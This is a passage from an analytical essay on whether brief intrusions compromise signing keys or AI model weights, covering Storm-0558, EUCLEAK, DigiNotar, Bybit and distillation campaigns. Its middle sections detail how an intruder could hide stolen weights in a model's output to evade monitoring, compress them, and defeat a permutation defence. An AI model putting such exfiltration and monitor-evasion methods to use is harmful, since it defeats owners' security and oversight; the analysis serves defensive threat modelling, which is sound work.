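As of its November 2025 progress report, Microsoft had moved about 95% of the machines that sign enterprise tokens to confidential computing. Standard libraries were checking more than 94% of those tokens within the company, which makes another mistake like the mail developers' less likely. Microsoft had split many of its signing keys so that each covers less, and adopted a policy of keeping security logs for two years. Some logging work was unfinished, with 72% of services fully compliant with the company's standard log format.

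Storing keys in hardware slows an intruder trying to copy them, and dividing the keys reduces what one forged token can open. These measures are part of a wider security programme. Microsoft's *July 2026 SFI progress report* (2026) states that three of the programme's objectives have reached their target, three are nearing completion and twelve have made significant progress. Microsoft's *Securing our future* (2026), published the same month, adds that the company has isolated 98.7% of the credentials that could have let an intruder move between its environments.

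### Whether better records would have settled it

A supporter of the second view can reply that Microsoft kept poor records and that an owner with good records could have applied the bound. The Board largely supports this. It says Microsoft lacked the logs to determine how or when the theft took place. It recommends that cloud companies log all access to their identity systems and the private keys inside them, and keep those logs for as long as a key is in use and at least two years after it expires. If Microsoft had followed this rule, its investigators would have had records going back to 2016.

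A list of the tokens Microsoft had issued would have helped even sooner. After a 2009 attack by a group linked to Storm-0558, Google redesigned its login system to give each credential a unique identifier, wherever possible, and record it in a database. A forged token doesn't appear in the database, so Google can reject it on first use. The Board notes that cloud companies can't do this for outside services that accept their logins.

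Investigators still learned a good deal from the existing records about how the group had used the key. Once Microsoft had revoked the key, none of the company's own systems were signing with it, so any further token signed with it had to be a forgery. This helped Microsoft determine what it believes is the exact number of people targeted. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) couldn't forge a token without the key, but it reproduced the way the group had downloaded mail and concluded that the group could not have avoided leaving entries in the mail-access log.

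Few if any of the other victims had that log, because it cost extra, and Microsoft could not supply entries it had never collected. The Commerce Department first heard on 21 June that the group had taken its data, but logs that Microsoft provided later showed access from 6 June.

The theft would have been harder to reconstruct, even with complete logs. If the key did leave in a crash dump, a log of the key store would show nothing unusual. A log of the debugging area might show someone opening a crash dump, which is routine work for engineers there. Investigators would have recognized that entry as a theft only if they knew the file contained the key, and Microsoft said its scanning tools had limitations. Better records would have ruled out many of the 46 hypotheses, but more than one might have remained.

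### What each kind of record can establish

An entry in a reliable log is good evidence that something happened, but a missing entry is evidence that nothing happened only if the log was complete and the intruder could not alter it. Four kinds of record can help an owner estimate the most damage the intruder could have done.

HSM logs can put an upper limit on the number of signatures an intruder obtained. If a device's counter rose by 53 during an intrusion and the company's release system requested 50 signatures, the intruder obtained three. If the log also includes a digest of each signed file, the company can identify those three files and warn customers.

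But if the intruder controlled the release system, they could have included their own files among the 50 and made the totals match. An intruder with administrator rights over the HSM might also be able to clear its log or, if the device's settings permit, export the key. And if a copy of the key ever existed outside the device, a thief who has that copy can sign with it as often as they like without changing the counter.

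**Public certificate logs** record the certificates that identify websites. Several organisations run them, and anyone can search them for certificates issued in a given name. The major browsers reject a certificate without proof that it is in the logs. An intruder who controls a certification authority can't erase entries from someone else's log, so the authority can search the logs for certificates it never meant to issue.

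A thief who has the authority's key can still sign a certificate offline and keep it out of the logs. Browsers that require proof of logging will reject it, but other programs may not check. The logs don't help if the thief took a website's own key, because the website's existing certificate already covers that key and the thief doesn't need a new one.

Apple keeps the notarization records, so an intruder in a software company's network can't edit them. But the records cover only software submitted to Apple, so OpenAI's review of them after the Axios incident could not rule out malware that a thief had signed offline.

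The total amount of data sent out during an intrusion can limit how much the intruder could have copied, and this is far more useful for weights than for keys. If a model's weights take up 3.6 TB and the machines holding them sent out only 40 GB, the intruder could have sent at most about 1% of the files over that network in their original form. The owner can establish this without identifying which traffic was suspicious. The same measurement can't rule out the theft of a 32-byte key, because even a tiny amount of traffic could contain it.

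This bound fails if the intruder controlled the equipment that counts the traffic, or if the data left by a route that nobody measured, such as a portable drive. It can also fail if the owner measured traffic over the wrong period. An intruder might copy the weights to a forgotten storage account inside the company in the first ten minutes, then move them out slowly over the next month. Once a full copy is outside, the thief can run the model without producing any traffic on the owner's network.

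Keeping the record where the intruder could not have reached it, preferably with a different organisation, helps with all four. DigiNotar, a Dutch certification authority, kept its logs on the servers an intruder took over in 2011, so it couldn't rely on them to show which certificates the intruder had issued. In the Axios incident, OpenAI relied on the timing of a job to conclude that the theft had probably failed, but the malicious code ran inside that job. The conclusion is therefore only as strong as OpenAI's assurance that the code could not have altered the job's records.

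### When a record is missing

An owner with gaps in the records can still use the bound by assuming the worst plausible value for whatever is missing. If nobody knows when the access began, the owner counts T from the last date they can show the system was clean. If nobody knows which permissions the intruder gained, the owner assumes administrator rights.

Under these assumptions, a signing key usually has to be replaced. One unexplained hour with administrator rights is enough to copy any key that software can read, and an owner who keeps the key in an HSM would have to show that it had never existed anywhere else to avoid replacing it. So when the records are poor, the second view leads to nearly the same advice about keys as the first.

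Even under worst-case assumptions, brief access does not always give an intruder enough time to copy all of a model's weights. A network cable has a maximum speed whatever the intruder's permissions, and the owner can look up that speed without relying on a log. If the weights could not have passed through the cable in the time available, the intruder did not take a complete copy that way.

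## How much can be copied in a short time

An intruder who can read a signing key can copy it almost immediately, so for most keys it makes no difference whether the access lasted a minute or a day. Copying out model weights can take minutes to years, depending on the route, so the length of access can determine whether the intruder left with a usable copy.

### Keys in files and in memory

Ordinary software that signs with a key usually stores one copy in a file and loads another into memory. The owner can encrypt the file, but the program needs the unencrypted key to calculate a signature, so an intruder with administrator rights can take it from memory. Copying the key from either place takes a fraction of a second.

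Someone with physical access may be able to recover a key even after the computer loses power. Main memory stores each bit as an electric charge that the computer has to keep renewing, and many people assumed that the charges vanished as soon as the power went off. *Lest We Remember* (Halderman, Schoen and colleagues, 2008) showed that the memory chips in most computers of the time kept their contents for several seconds at room temperature, even when removed from the machine. The contents decayed gradually, which left time to read them.

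Cooling the memory chips gave the researchers more time to copy the data before it decayed. Bradner (2008) reports that they used a can of compressed-gas duster and could in many cases find the key to the computer's encrypted disk. The Pwnie Awards' *The 2008 Pwnie Winner For Most Innovative Research* (2008) credits them with ways to recognise a key in memory and to reconstruct it after some of its bits had decayed. Their software defeated the disk encryption on Windows, OS X and Linux.

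A cold boot attack needs no password and little equipment, but the attacker must reach the computer while it is running or very soon after it loses power. The experiments were on disk-encryption keys, but a signing key in the same memory would be similarly exposed.

*Lest We Remember* suggested partial defences but offered "no simple remedy". Some newer processors can encrypt everything they write to main memory, using a key that stays inside the processor. If the owner has turned this feature on, a thief who removes the memory gets unreadable data. An older laptop that its owner shut down an hour before the theft no longer has keys in memory, but a sleeping one may, because sleep mode keeps the memory powered.

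### Keys inside security hardware

Manufacturers build security hardware to keep a key secret even from someone holding the device. The hardware often contains a secure element, a small chip that generates keys, stores them and signs with them. These chips are in bank cards, passports and the tokens people plug into a computer to log in.

In 2024, Thomas Roche of the security company NinjaLab published EUCLEAK, a way to extract private keys from secure elements made by Infineon, one of the largest manufacturers. He demonstrated it on a YubiKey 5Ci, a login token made by Yubico. The flaw was in Infineon's software for ECDSA, a widely used signature method. An ECDSA device picks a new secret number for every signature, and anyone who learns the number used for a single signature can calculate the private key. On Infineon's chips, the duration of one step varied slightly with this number. The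 software disguised the number with a random mask that was too short to protect it.

The attack described in *EUCLEAK* (Roche, 2025) requires physical access to the device. The attacker must open it to reach the chip, then use a probe and an oscilloscope to record the chip's electromagnetic emissions while it signs. Recording takes a few minutes. Calculating the key from the recordings takes between an hour and a day, but the attacker can return the device before starting the calculation.

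According to NinjaLab, the attack also takes expensive equipment, custom software and technical skill. In *Adventures in EM Side-channel Attacks*, Kondziela (2025) describes his team's two-week attempt to repeat the work at the security company NCC Group. The team made its own probe from thin cable because it couldn't get a commercial one in time. It captured the signal that leaks the key, but ran out of time before recovering a key. A capable team can therefore use the published research to reproduce the measurement quickly, though the remaining steps may take much longer.

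Yubico's *Security Advisory YSA-2024-03 Infineon ECDSA Private Key Recovery* (2024) notes that an attacker who has the device may also need a PIN, a username or a password to make it sign. Yubico rated the key-recovery flaw as moderate, with a severity score of 4.9 out of 10.

One of the affected products was the YubiHSM 2, a small HSM. To attack it, someone would need the physical device and a login that let them request signatures with the key. An owner would normally assume that such a person could use the key but not copy it. EUCLEAK shows that this assumption can fail when the person can place a probe next to the device's chip. NinjaLab says the flaw went unnoticed through 14 years and about 80 evaluations at the highest level of Common Criteria, an international certification scheme. An intruder who reaches an HSM only over a network can't place a probe next to its chip, so they can't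 copy the key with this attack.

Yubico replaced Infineon's software with its own in YubiKeys from version 5.7, which began shipping in May 2024, and in the YubiHSM 2 from version 2.4.0, announced that September. It doesn't allow software updates on YubiKeys it has already sold, and said it had no replacement programme. Owners of older devices can protect signing keys by switching from ECDSA to another signature method, such as RSA. Switching is harder for ordinary logins, because the tokens' login standard uses ECDSA by default.

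Other manufacturers' products had the same problem. Swissbit's *Security Advisory SB-2024-01* (2024), for example, lists its iShield Key 1 tokens with firmware older than 3.35.0 as affected. By March 2025, Infineon had new software versions for most of its chip families, but Roche knew of none for the older family that includes the chip in the YubiKey he attacked. According to heise online's *EUCLEAK*, Germany's information security agency, the BSI, said it had recertified some of the security chips used in computers after a software fix.

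A buyer can't tell from a certificate alone that a chip is safe from the attack. One certificate, which the BSI (2025) issued for a group of Infineon chips, covers three software versions that Roche lists as affected and one that he lists as new. The buyer has to find out which version the product contains.

An attacker needs time to recover a key from the recordings, which gives the owner a little time to respond. If a token disappears for an afternoon, Yubico advises removing it promptly from every account it can open. An owner who does this within the hour may finish before the attacker recovers the key. Removal is still necessary if the token comes back in working order, because an attacker who made the recordings no longer needs it.

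### How long the weights take to send

The minimum time to send a file is its size divided by the speed of the connection. The 3.6 TB of a GPT-4-sized model is 2.88 × 10¹³ bits. Sending it takes 48 minutes at 10 gigabits per second, a common speed for a server in a data centre, and 3.3 days at 100 megabits per second, closer to the speed of a small office's connection.

An hour of access could therefore be enough to copy the whole model over the first connection, but only 45 GB, or 1.25% of it, over the second. Real transfers are slower because other traffic shares the connection and the disks may not deliver the data fast enough. The owner can still use the calculated time as a minimum.

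The owner has to calculate the copying time from the speed of the connection the intruder could have used. If a company rents its servers from a cloud provider, an intruder may be able to copy the files to another customer's storage at the same provider, over much faster links than the company's own internet connection. Even if the access was too brief to copy the weights over the slower connection, the intruder may still have had time to take them.

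The file size also depends on which copy the intruder reached. Brown and colleagues cite RAND's observation that companies commonly run models at a half or a quarter of their original size. At a quarter of the size, the same model takes 12 minutes to copy at 10 gigabits per second and 20 hours at 100 megabits per second. Kimi K3, at about 1.56 TB, would take 21 minutes and about 35 hours at those speeds. An owner who bases the calculation on the full-size files in storage may wrongly conclude that an intruder on an inference server had too little time to copy the model.

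### When the intruder has to stay hidden

Someone who fills a company's connection for 48 minutes is likely to be noticed if the company monitors its traffic. Brown and colleagues estimate how long the theft takes for an intruder who avoids attracting attention. Their intruder already controls an inference server and can read the weights, but the owner inspects everything that leaves the server. The intruder therefore has to hide the weights in the model's ordinary output to accounts the intruder controls. The goal is to steal the actual weights rather than train an imitation on the model's answers.

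The number of days the theft takes is

T = M × c / (E × N × s).

Three of the letters used in earlier formulas have new meanings here:

- T is the time in days until the last of the weights has left.
- M is the size of the model in bits before any compression.
- c is the fraction of that size left after compression, so c = 1 means no compression.
- E is the number of bits the service sends to each user per day.
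- N is the number of accounts the intruder uses each day.
- s is the share of the output that can carry hidden data.

The formula divides the amount the intruder has to move by the amount they can move in a day. If the owner has a probability p of detecting them on any given day, the probability that they finish undetected is

(1 − p)ᵀ.

Brown and colleagues use a model size of M = 2.88 × 10¹³ bits, as above. They assume that the service has 100 million daily users and that the intruder can control 0.2% of them without arousing suspicion, which gives N = 200,000. They also assume s = 0.1, c = 1/32 with compression, and a daily detection probability of p = 0.001.

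E depends on what people use the service for. If the average user receives ten pages of text a day, E is 240,000 bits. The intruder can then move 240,000 × 200,000 × 0.1 = 4.8 billion bits a day, so copying the uncompressed model takes 6,000 days, more than 16 years. The chance of remaining undetected for that long is 0.999⁶⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.25%. Compression cuts the time to 188 days and raises that chance to 83%.

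The same calculation for their other patterns of use gives the following results.

| What the average user receives each day | Time without compression | Chance of success | Time with 32-fold compression | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten pages of text | 6,000 days | 0.25% | 188 days | 83% |
| The text and one image | 118 days | 89% | 3.7 days | 99.6% |
| Those and 30 minutes of voice | 5.9 days | 99.4% | 4.5 hours | over 99.9% |
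| Those and 30 minutes of video | 3.7 hours | over 99.9% | 7 minutes | over 99.9% |

The content the service sends its users affects how long the theft takes even more than compression does. One image contains about 50 times as many bits as ten pages of text, so adding an image a day shortens the theft more than compression by a factor of 32 does. Brown and colleagues describe the video case as a hypothetical future use.

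Model weights are hard to steal from the text-only service because text is compact. On these assumptions, all the text that 100 million users receive in a day comes to 3 TB, which is smaller than the model. The owner could therefore cap outgoing data at a low level without inconveniencing those users.

### How much depends on the detection rate

The probabilities in the table depend on p, which Brown and colleagues assumed rather than measured. They call it highly situational and reason that an intruder would limit their activity to keep it low. A value of 0.001 means the owner takes 1,000 days on average, nearly three years, to notice an intruder who remains active.

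Intruders have sometimes gone undetected for long periods. In the interview *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Nevo, whose team at RAND studied weight theft, says the group that attacked customers of the software company SolarWinds had about 14 months of undetected access to the organisations it had broken into. If the daily chance of detection, p, were 0.001, an intruder would have a 65% chance of lasting that long, but if p were 0.01, the chance would be only 1.4%. One well-known success can't establish how often intruders are usually detected, and this group did not have to move a frontier model's weights out of a closely monitored server.

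The results depend on p, the owner's chance of detecting the intruder each day. At 1%, the compressed theft from a text-only service succeeds 15% of the time, and at 5% it almost never succeeds. The compressed theft from a service with images takes less than four days, which leaves the owner few chances to detect it, so it still succeeds 96% of the time at 1% and 83% at 5%. The conclusion that compression makes theft from an image service practical is therefore fairly robust to the choice of p, but the 83% figure for a text-only service holds only if detection is very unlikely.

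The formula also treats p as fixed however fast the intruder works, so the figures in the table assume that an intruder can be both fast and inconspicuous. But 200,000 accounts all receiving altered output are probably easier to notice than 2,000, and Brown and colleagues acknowledge that their model leaves this out. With 2,000 accounts, the compressed theft from the image service takes 368 days instead of 3.7.

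### How far the weights can shrink

Compression shrinks a model by storing its parameters less precisely, much as a JPEG does with a photograph. Companies compress their models too, but theirs must still run quickly and answer well, whereas a thief can accept a copy that barely works at first and repair it with further training. Brown and colleagues tested how much smaller a model can get with this approach.

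They tested the method on two models from Alibaba's Qwen2 family, with 1.5 billion and 7 billion parameters. They compressed each model, restored its weights as well as they could, and retrained it. They then tested it on MMLU, a set of four-option multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects, where guessing scores about 25%.

| Model | Tokens of retraining | Bits per parameter | MMLU score |
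|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B | None (original) | 16 | 56.5 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 1 billion | 2.03 | 55.5 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 1 billion | 1.15 | 54.9 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 1 billion | 0.58 | 48.4 |
| Qwen2-7B | None (original) | 16 | 70.5 |
| Qwen2-7B | 50 million | 3.01 | 65.5 |
| Qwen2-7B | 50 million | 2.26 | 61.2 |
| Qwen2-7B | 50 million | 1.5 | 48.5 |

The smaller model lost only 1.6 points at 1.15 bits per parameter. Brown and colleagues call this 16-fold compression, though going from 16 bits to 1.15 is closer to 14-fold. A leading method designed for running models efficiently scored 23.5 at the same size, no better than guessing. The retraining used about 0.01% as much text as the original training, so a thief would still avoid nearly all of the original training cost.

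Retraining alone can't account for the result. When Brown and colleagues retrained a model with random weights the same way, it scored 25.6 on MMLU, again about the same as guessing. Nearly all the knowledge that MMLU measured must have survived in the compressed weights.

MMLU may understate the damage, though. The team also measured how well each model predicted ordinary web text. At 1.15 bits, the smaller model's average error (log loss) rose from 3.28 to 3.69, which means it typically gave the correct next token about a third less probability than the original did. A thief who wanted a model for long programming tasks would care about abilities that a multiple-choice test hardly measures.

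The larger model lost more, dropping 5 points at 3.01 bits per parameter (only about fivefold compression) and 22 points at 1.5 bits. But it received a twentieth as much retraining as the smaller one, so the experiment can't show whether larger models are harder to compress or this one needed more retraining.

Brown and colleagues suspect that larger models are easier to compress. They base this on the average error in the weights, which is how far the restored numbers are from the originals. In one family of models, this error fell as the models grew. For Meta's Llama-3-70B, which has 70 billion parameters, it stayed very low down to 0.1 bits per parameter, which would be 160-fold compression. They lacked the computing resources to run full task tests on the Llama models, and a small average error doesn't guarantee a working model, because some weights matter much more than others.

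This uncertainty affects the earlier estimates, because the 32-fold compression in the table corresponds to half a bit per parameter. That is less than Brown and colleagues tested on either Qwen2 model, and the smaller one had already lost 8 points at 0.58 bits. At 1.15 bits per parameter, which has better support, the theft would take 431 days from the text-only service, with a 65% chance of success, and 8.5 days from the one with images, with a 99% chance. If 160-fold compression worked on a frontier model, those times would fall to 38 days for the text-only service and 18 hours for the one with images. These last two figures are only a warning, since the largest model with a task score in these experiments has less than 1% as many parameters as the one in the calculation.

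Owners can do little to make their weights less compressible. Brown and colleagues tried retraining a small model so that its weights had fewer patterns to exploit, and it became only 3% to 10% harder to compress. At best, that would lengthen the copying time from 188 days to 206.

### What an intruder could take in a few hours

All of these estimates assume the intruder stays as long as the theft takes. The same numbers are more reassuring if the intruder has only a few hours. In one hour, a hidden transfer would move about 0.02% of the compressed model from the text-only service and about 1.1% from the service with images. Eight hours at the service with images would yield 9%. A hidden transfer could copy the whole model in an afternoon only if the service sends users large amounts of voice or video.

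The intruder would also need to prepare in advance, and someone whose malicious code happens to run in a company's build job for a few minutes is unlikely to have 200,000 accounts ready to receive the model's output. Compressing the weights also takes time, because the method searches the whole model for groups of similar weights, and the formula leaves out this computing. Brown and colleagues suggest that an intruder could compress and send one piece at a time to avoid notice, but that would take up more of a short visit.

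An intruder who doesn't need to hide benefits much more from compression. At 1.15 bits per parameter, the 3.6 TB model shrinks to about 259 GB. Sending it takes under six hours instead of 3.3 days at 100 megabits per second, and three and a half minutes at 10 gigabits per second. If the network has no effective cap on outgoing data, a ten-minute visit is therefore not short enough to show that the weights are safe, unless the intruder could not have compressed them in that time or beforehand.

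Several short visits can add up to a long one. The weights of a finished model don't change, so someone who copies a different tenth of them on each of ten visits ends up with all of them. The owner should therefore count the total time across all visits. A model still in training is less exposed to this because its weights keep changing, but any versions the owner saves during training stay fixed and can be copied in parts.

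One proposed defence is to convert a finished model's weights every few minutes into different numbers that produce exactly the same answers, so that pieces an intruder took at different times would not fit together. Brown and colleagues tested this defence and found a way to line up the pieces mathematically. They recovered the performance of a single layer in tens of training steps, but rebuilding the whole model at once proved much harder. They conclude that this defence isn't sufficient alone. Of the measures they tried, they prefer a hidden watermark, which only helps to trace a copy after the theft.

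### An insider with a drive

Network speed and bandwidth caps don't limit someone who can plug a drive into the server, because the weights never cross the network.

A portable drive that holds the full 3.6 TB fits in a pocket. Many such drives connect at up to 10 gigabits per second, the same speed as the fast network connection, so copying takes at least 48 minutes. It usually takes longer because few drives can keep writing at full speed. At full speed, five minutes is enough to copy 375 GB. That is about a tenth of the original files, but more than the size of the whole model if the insider has already compressed it to 1.15 bits per parameter.

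The risk grows with the number of people who can read the weights. In the interview with Rodriguez and Harris, Nevo imagines a company that lets 50 employees read them and is 98% confident in each one. If the employees act independently, the chance that at least one leaks the weights is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%. With only five such employees, it is about 10%. Nevo doubts that any chief executive knows 50 people well enough to be that confident in them, since the weights are worth hundreds of millions of dollars and someone might bribe or extort the staff.

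Network traffic logs do not help investigators when an insider copies files directly to a drive. Records of devices connected to the server, door logs and camera footage may show whether a drive was attached and how long the insider was alone with the machine, provided the insider could not alter them.

Even a reliable time limit may not be enough, because an insider can pull out a disk that already contains the weights. This takes seconds, since nothing has to be copied. The owner would probably notice the missing disk, but by then only encryption could protect the weights.

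## What an intruder can do by using a secret without copying it

An intruder can use a key inside a hardware security module (HSM) without the key ever leaving the hardware. How much harm this does depends on what the intruder has the device sign, because some signatures let whoever holds them keep acting in the owner's name for years.

### Signatures that hand on authority

A hardware security module (HSM) does the same calculation whatever it signs. It normally receives only a short digest, so it can't distinguish an invoice from a certificate that creates a new certification authority. The two signatures differ in what other people's computers will do after checking them.

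Suppose an intruder gets one false document signed, such as a contract. The document may stay valid indefinitely and cost the owner a great deal of money. But the intruder needs the HSM again to sign a second document.

A subordinate certificate is much more dangerous. The intruder generates a key pair on their own laptop, prepares a certificate that names the public key as a subordinate authority's, and has the real authority's key sign it. From then on, the intruder can use the laptop to issue any number of certificates that browsers trace back to the real authority, and the HSM's log will contain only one extra signature.

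A signed software update can have the same effect if it adds the intruder's public key to the list that customers' devices accept.

Login tokens vary more in the access they give. A token for an ordinary employee opens that person's account until it expires, which might be an hour or several months later. Some systems also let the holder exchange a token for a fresh one, so a single signature can give access long after the original token's expiry date. With an administrator's token, an intruder can do lasting harm even if the token expires within the hour, by creating another account that remains. Storm-0558 had a copy of Microsoft's key and could forge tokens at will, but an intruder who gets one well-chosen token signed might not need a copy.

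Brief use of a signing key amounts to full compromise when the intruder gets something signed that remains usable after the access ends and can itself authorise more. A forged contract remains usable but authorises nothing further, and an administrator's token is harmless if the owner cancels it before anyone uses it. The compromise is only partial if the new authority is limited. For example, a subordinate certificate valid only for one company's websites gives the intruder a lasting part of the certificate authority's power.

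An owner can learn only a limited amount from counting signatures, because one signature on a subordinate certificate may do the owner more harm than thousands on ordinary documents.

### DigiNotar, 2011

DigiNotar was a Dutch certification authority that issued certificates for websites, legally binding electronic signatures and government services. *Black Tulip* (2012), by Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues at the security company Fox-IT, gives the fullest account of the intrusion that put DigiNotar out of business. Fox-IT investigated first for DigiNotar and then for the Dutch interior ministry.

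The intruder entered DigiNotar's network through its public web servers on 17 June 2011. By 1 July they had reached the closed part of the network, where eight servers ran the company's certification authorities. The private keys were in a hardware security module (HSM) in a highly secured room. The module never released a key unencrypted, and staff had to activate each key with a smartcard and a PIN.

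Those precautions should have stopped someone who was only on the network, but many of the keys were already active, so anyone who controlled the servers could use them. Certification authorities regularly publish signed lists of the certificates they have revoked, and several of DigiNotar's servers produced these lists automatically. Hoogstraaten and colleagues inferred from this that the keys used to sign the lists were always active.

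DigiNotar had no records of when staff had activated keys. It had grounds to rule out misuse for only one group of certificate authorities, which served card payments in shops. The company said the smartcard for those keys had been in a vault throughout.

The intruder first tried to sign certificates on 2 July and failed. On 10 July the intruder succeeded, issuing 198 certificates from one server in four hours that evening and another 85 from a second server the same day. The intruder issued 124 more on 18 July and another 124 on 20 July, bringing the known total to 531, although DigiNotar said the 20 July batch duplicated the one from 18 July. The certificates carried 53 names, including those of Google, Skype, Facebook and the CIA.

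On 19 July, DigiNotar repaired an automated test that compared its certificates with its office records, and the test found certificates that had no record. Over the next eight days, staff revoked the false certificates they could find, and by the end of the month they believed they had contained the incident. They had missed a certificate, valid for two years, that covered all of Google's sites under google.com. Someone, presumably the intruder, had deleted the record of it.

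Large-scale use of that certificate began on 4 August, 11 days after the last trace of the intruder in DigiNotar's network. An attacker redirected people in Iran who were trying to reach Google, most likely by feeding false addresses to the servers that look up where a website is. Their browsers accepted the false certificate because it had a valid DigiNotar signature, and made an encrypted connection to the attacker.

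Browsers can also check with a certification authority whether a certificate is still good. Nobody had revoked the false certificate, so DigiNotar's service confirmed it in reply to 654,313 requests. These came from 298,140 internet addresses, which is only a rough guide to how many people were affected, because several people can share an address. About 95% of the requests came from Iran, and most of the others that the investigators sampled came through services that hide a user's location.

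Google's Chrome browser revealed the interception because it made an extra check on certificates for Google's own sites. An Iranian Gmail user posted Chrome's warning on a support forum on 28 August, and DigiNotar revoked the certificate the next day. By then the attacker had been able to collect passwords, login cookies and email for 25 days. Anyone who can read a mailbox can use it to reset the owner's passwords on other services, so some of the attacker's access probably outlasted the certificate.

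The intruder issued 531 certificates, but investigators could connect only one to mass interception. They also found a few status requests for other unknown certificates, which might have come from tests or attacks on fewer people.

The DigiNotar case only partly meets the condition for full compromise. A website certificate lets its holder pose as one site or group of sites, but not issue other certificates. The intruder put "Root CA" in the names of 187 certificates, which made them look as if they belonged to certification authorities. Software is supposed to ignore the name and check for a separate marker that permits a certificate to issue others. None of the 333 certificates whose contents investigators recovered had that marker.

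But the investigators never found the other 198, and they saw nothing that would have stopped the intruder from making certificates with the marker. Some software also ignored the marker. The intruder could have made more certificates and then restored an old backup of the logs to erase the evidence.

DigiNotar's software might have produced false certificates with the same serial numbers and dates as genuine ones. Revocation works by serial number, so the company could not have revoked such a certificate without revoking the genuine one too. Hoogstraaten and colleagues concluded that nobody could rely on any certificate from the affected authorities and that the standards required DigiNotar to revoke them all, so the result for the company was much the same as if the intruder had taken the keys.

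The Dutch government withdrew its trust in DigiNotar on 3 September and took control of its operations. Most browser makers that still accepted DigiNotar's certificates stopped accepting them. A court declared DigiNotar bankrupt on 20 September, two months after the company discovered the intrusion. *Operation Black Tulip*, a commentary by the EU cybersecurity agency ENISA, criticises DigiNotar for not immediately telling its customers or the authorities. The Dutch government's emergency response team first heard of the false Google certificate from its German counterpart in late August.

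### Bybit, February 2025

Thieves robbed the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit by deceiving the people who held the keys into signing away control of a wallet, not by breaking into a signing system.

Bybit kept a large amount of ether, the currency of the Ethereum network, in a "cold wallet" that it used only for occasional transfers. The wallet was a smart contract, a program that runs on the network. It carried out a transaction only if it received three valid signatures, each made with a different person's key. Staff prepared and approved transactions on a website run by another company, Safe.

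The attack began at Safe. The Hacker News' *Hackers Stole $1.5 Billion in Bybit Heist* (2025) reports Safe's own account that attackers infected a developer's Mac on 4 February, probably by tricking the developer into downloading a software project. The developer was one of very few people with higher access to Safe's systems. The attackers hijacked the developer's session tokens, which show that someone has already logged in, and so avoided the second login check. The Block's *Lazarus appears to compromise Safe developer machine* (2025) describes an interim investigation by the security company Sygnia, which found that the attackers then inserted a script aimed at Bybit's wallet.

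Rivas, Santos and Sanz (2025) explain in *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack* that the script left Safe's website working normally for everyone but Bybit. When one of Bybit's signers approved a transaction from the cold wallet, the script replaced the transaction just before the signer's wallet software or device signed it. It then put the original details back, so the next signer would also see the expected transfer.

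On 21 February, three signers approved what looked like a routine transfer to another of Bybit's wallets. Rivas and colleagues did not have access to the signers' screens, so they had to reconstruct part of what the signers saw, and they assume that Safe's website showed the intended transfer. The signers' own devices may have shown the real transaction, but as addresses and codes that are hard to interpret, and some devices can't display even those.

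The most important difference was in one field, which contained a 1 where an ordinary transfer has a 0. A 1 makes the wallet run code from another program as if it were the wallet's own. Even a careful signer might not have been alarmed by this, because Bybit had approved a legitimate transaction with the same setting on 14 January.

The wallet consisted of two programs. One held the money and stored the address of the other, which contained the rules, including the requirement for three signatures. The transaction the signers had approved replaced that address with the address of a program the attackers had written. Bybit's chief executive, Ben Zhou, later wrote in a post quoted by CoinGeek that "the signing message was to change the smart contract logic" of the wallet.

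From then on, the attackers could empty the wallet without another signature from Bybit. According to Rivas and colleagues, the attackers took assets worth more than $1.4 billion, including 401,347 ether. The FBI (2025) put the theft at about $1.5 billion and said North Korea was responsible.

Nothing in these accounts suggests that anyone copied the signers' keys. The signers still had them, but the wallet no longer required them. Trail of Bits' *How Threat Modeling Could Have Prevented the $1.5B Bybit Hack* (2025) points out that replacing the wallet's program bypassed the multiple-signature protection entirely. Requiring three people to sign had not prevented the replacement, because all three relied on the same altered website.

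Bybit could have used a wallet in which a signature could not give away this much control. Rivas and colleagues argue that a simpler program, able to make transfers but not to run arbitrary code, would have met Bybit's needs and made transactions easier to read. The attackers could not then have replaced the wallet's rules, but they might still have stolen all the ether by changing the amount and destination of a single transfer, unless the program also limited those. A single signature can therefore cause a ruinous loss without giving an attacker control of the wallet, if the owner allows one transaction to move everything.

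### Training another model on the answers

A single signature can have the full authority of the key because other people's computers are already set up to act on it. But an intruder who gets a model's answer to one programming question still can't answer the next one without the model. To gain lasting abilities from a model's answers, the intruder has to collect enough of them for distillation.

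To distill a model, a person writes many prompts on the subjects they care about, records the model's answers, and trains their own model to produce similar ones. If the examples are good and varied enough, the new model also improves on questions that weren't among them. The person never sees the original weights, and the new model can have a different size and architecture.

AI companies routinely distil their own models into smaller, cheaper versions. But in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (23 February 2026), Anthropic accuses three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of distilling its Claude models without permission. It says they used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude.

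The campaigns concentrated on reasoning, programming and the use of software tools, which Anthropic considers Claude's most distinctive abilities. Some of DeepSeek's prompts asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind a finished answer, which gives a new model more to learn from than the answer alone. Others asked Claude to grade answers against a set of criteria. A company can use such grades as the reward signal when it trains its own model.

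Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, and it says the companies used resellers that spread requests over many accounts. One reseller ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the distillation prompts with other customers' requests. When Anthropic closed an account, a new one took its place. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

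Anthropic says it identified the companies with high confidence from internet addresses, details attached to the requests and, in some cases, information from other firms. It didn't publish the underlying data, and it has an interest in the claims, since it competes with all three companies and cites the campaigns in support of US export controls on advanced chips. Fortune (2026) reported the claims as allegations. Anthropic also didn't report how much the companies' models improved as a result, so the number of exchanges is better evidence of the effort's scale than of its success.

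These figures still allow a rough comparison with brief access. The table assumes 1,000 tokens per answer and an output speed of 100 tokens a second per conversation. Real answers vary widely in length, especially in programming.

| Company | Exchanges, according to Anthropic | Time in one conversation at a time | Time in 1,000 conversations at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | 17 days | 25 minutes |
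| Moonshot AI | over 3.4 million | 1.1 years | 9.4 hours |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | 4.1 years | 36 hours |

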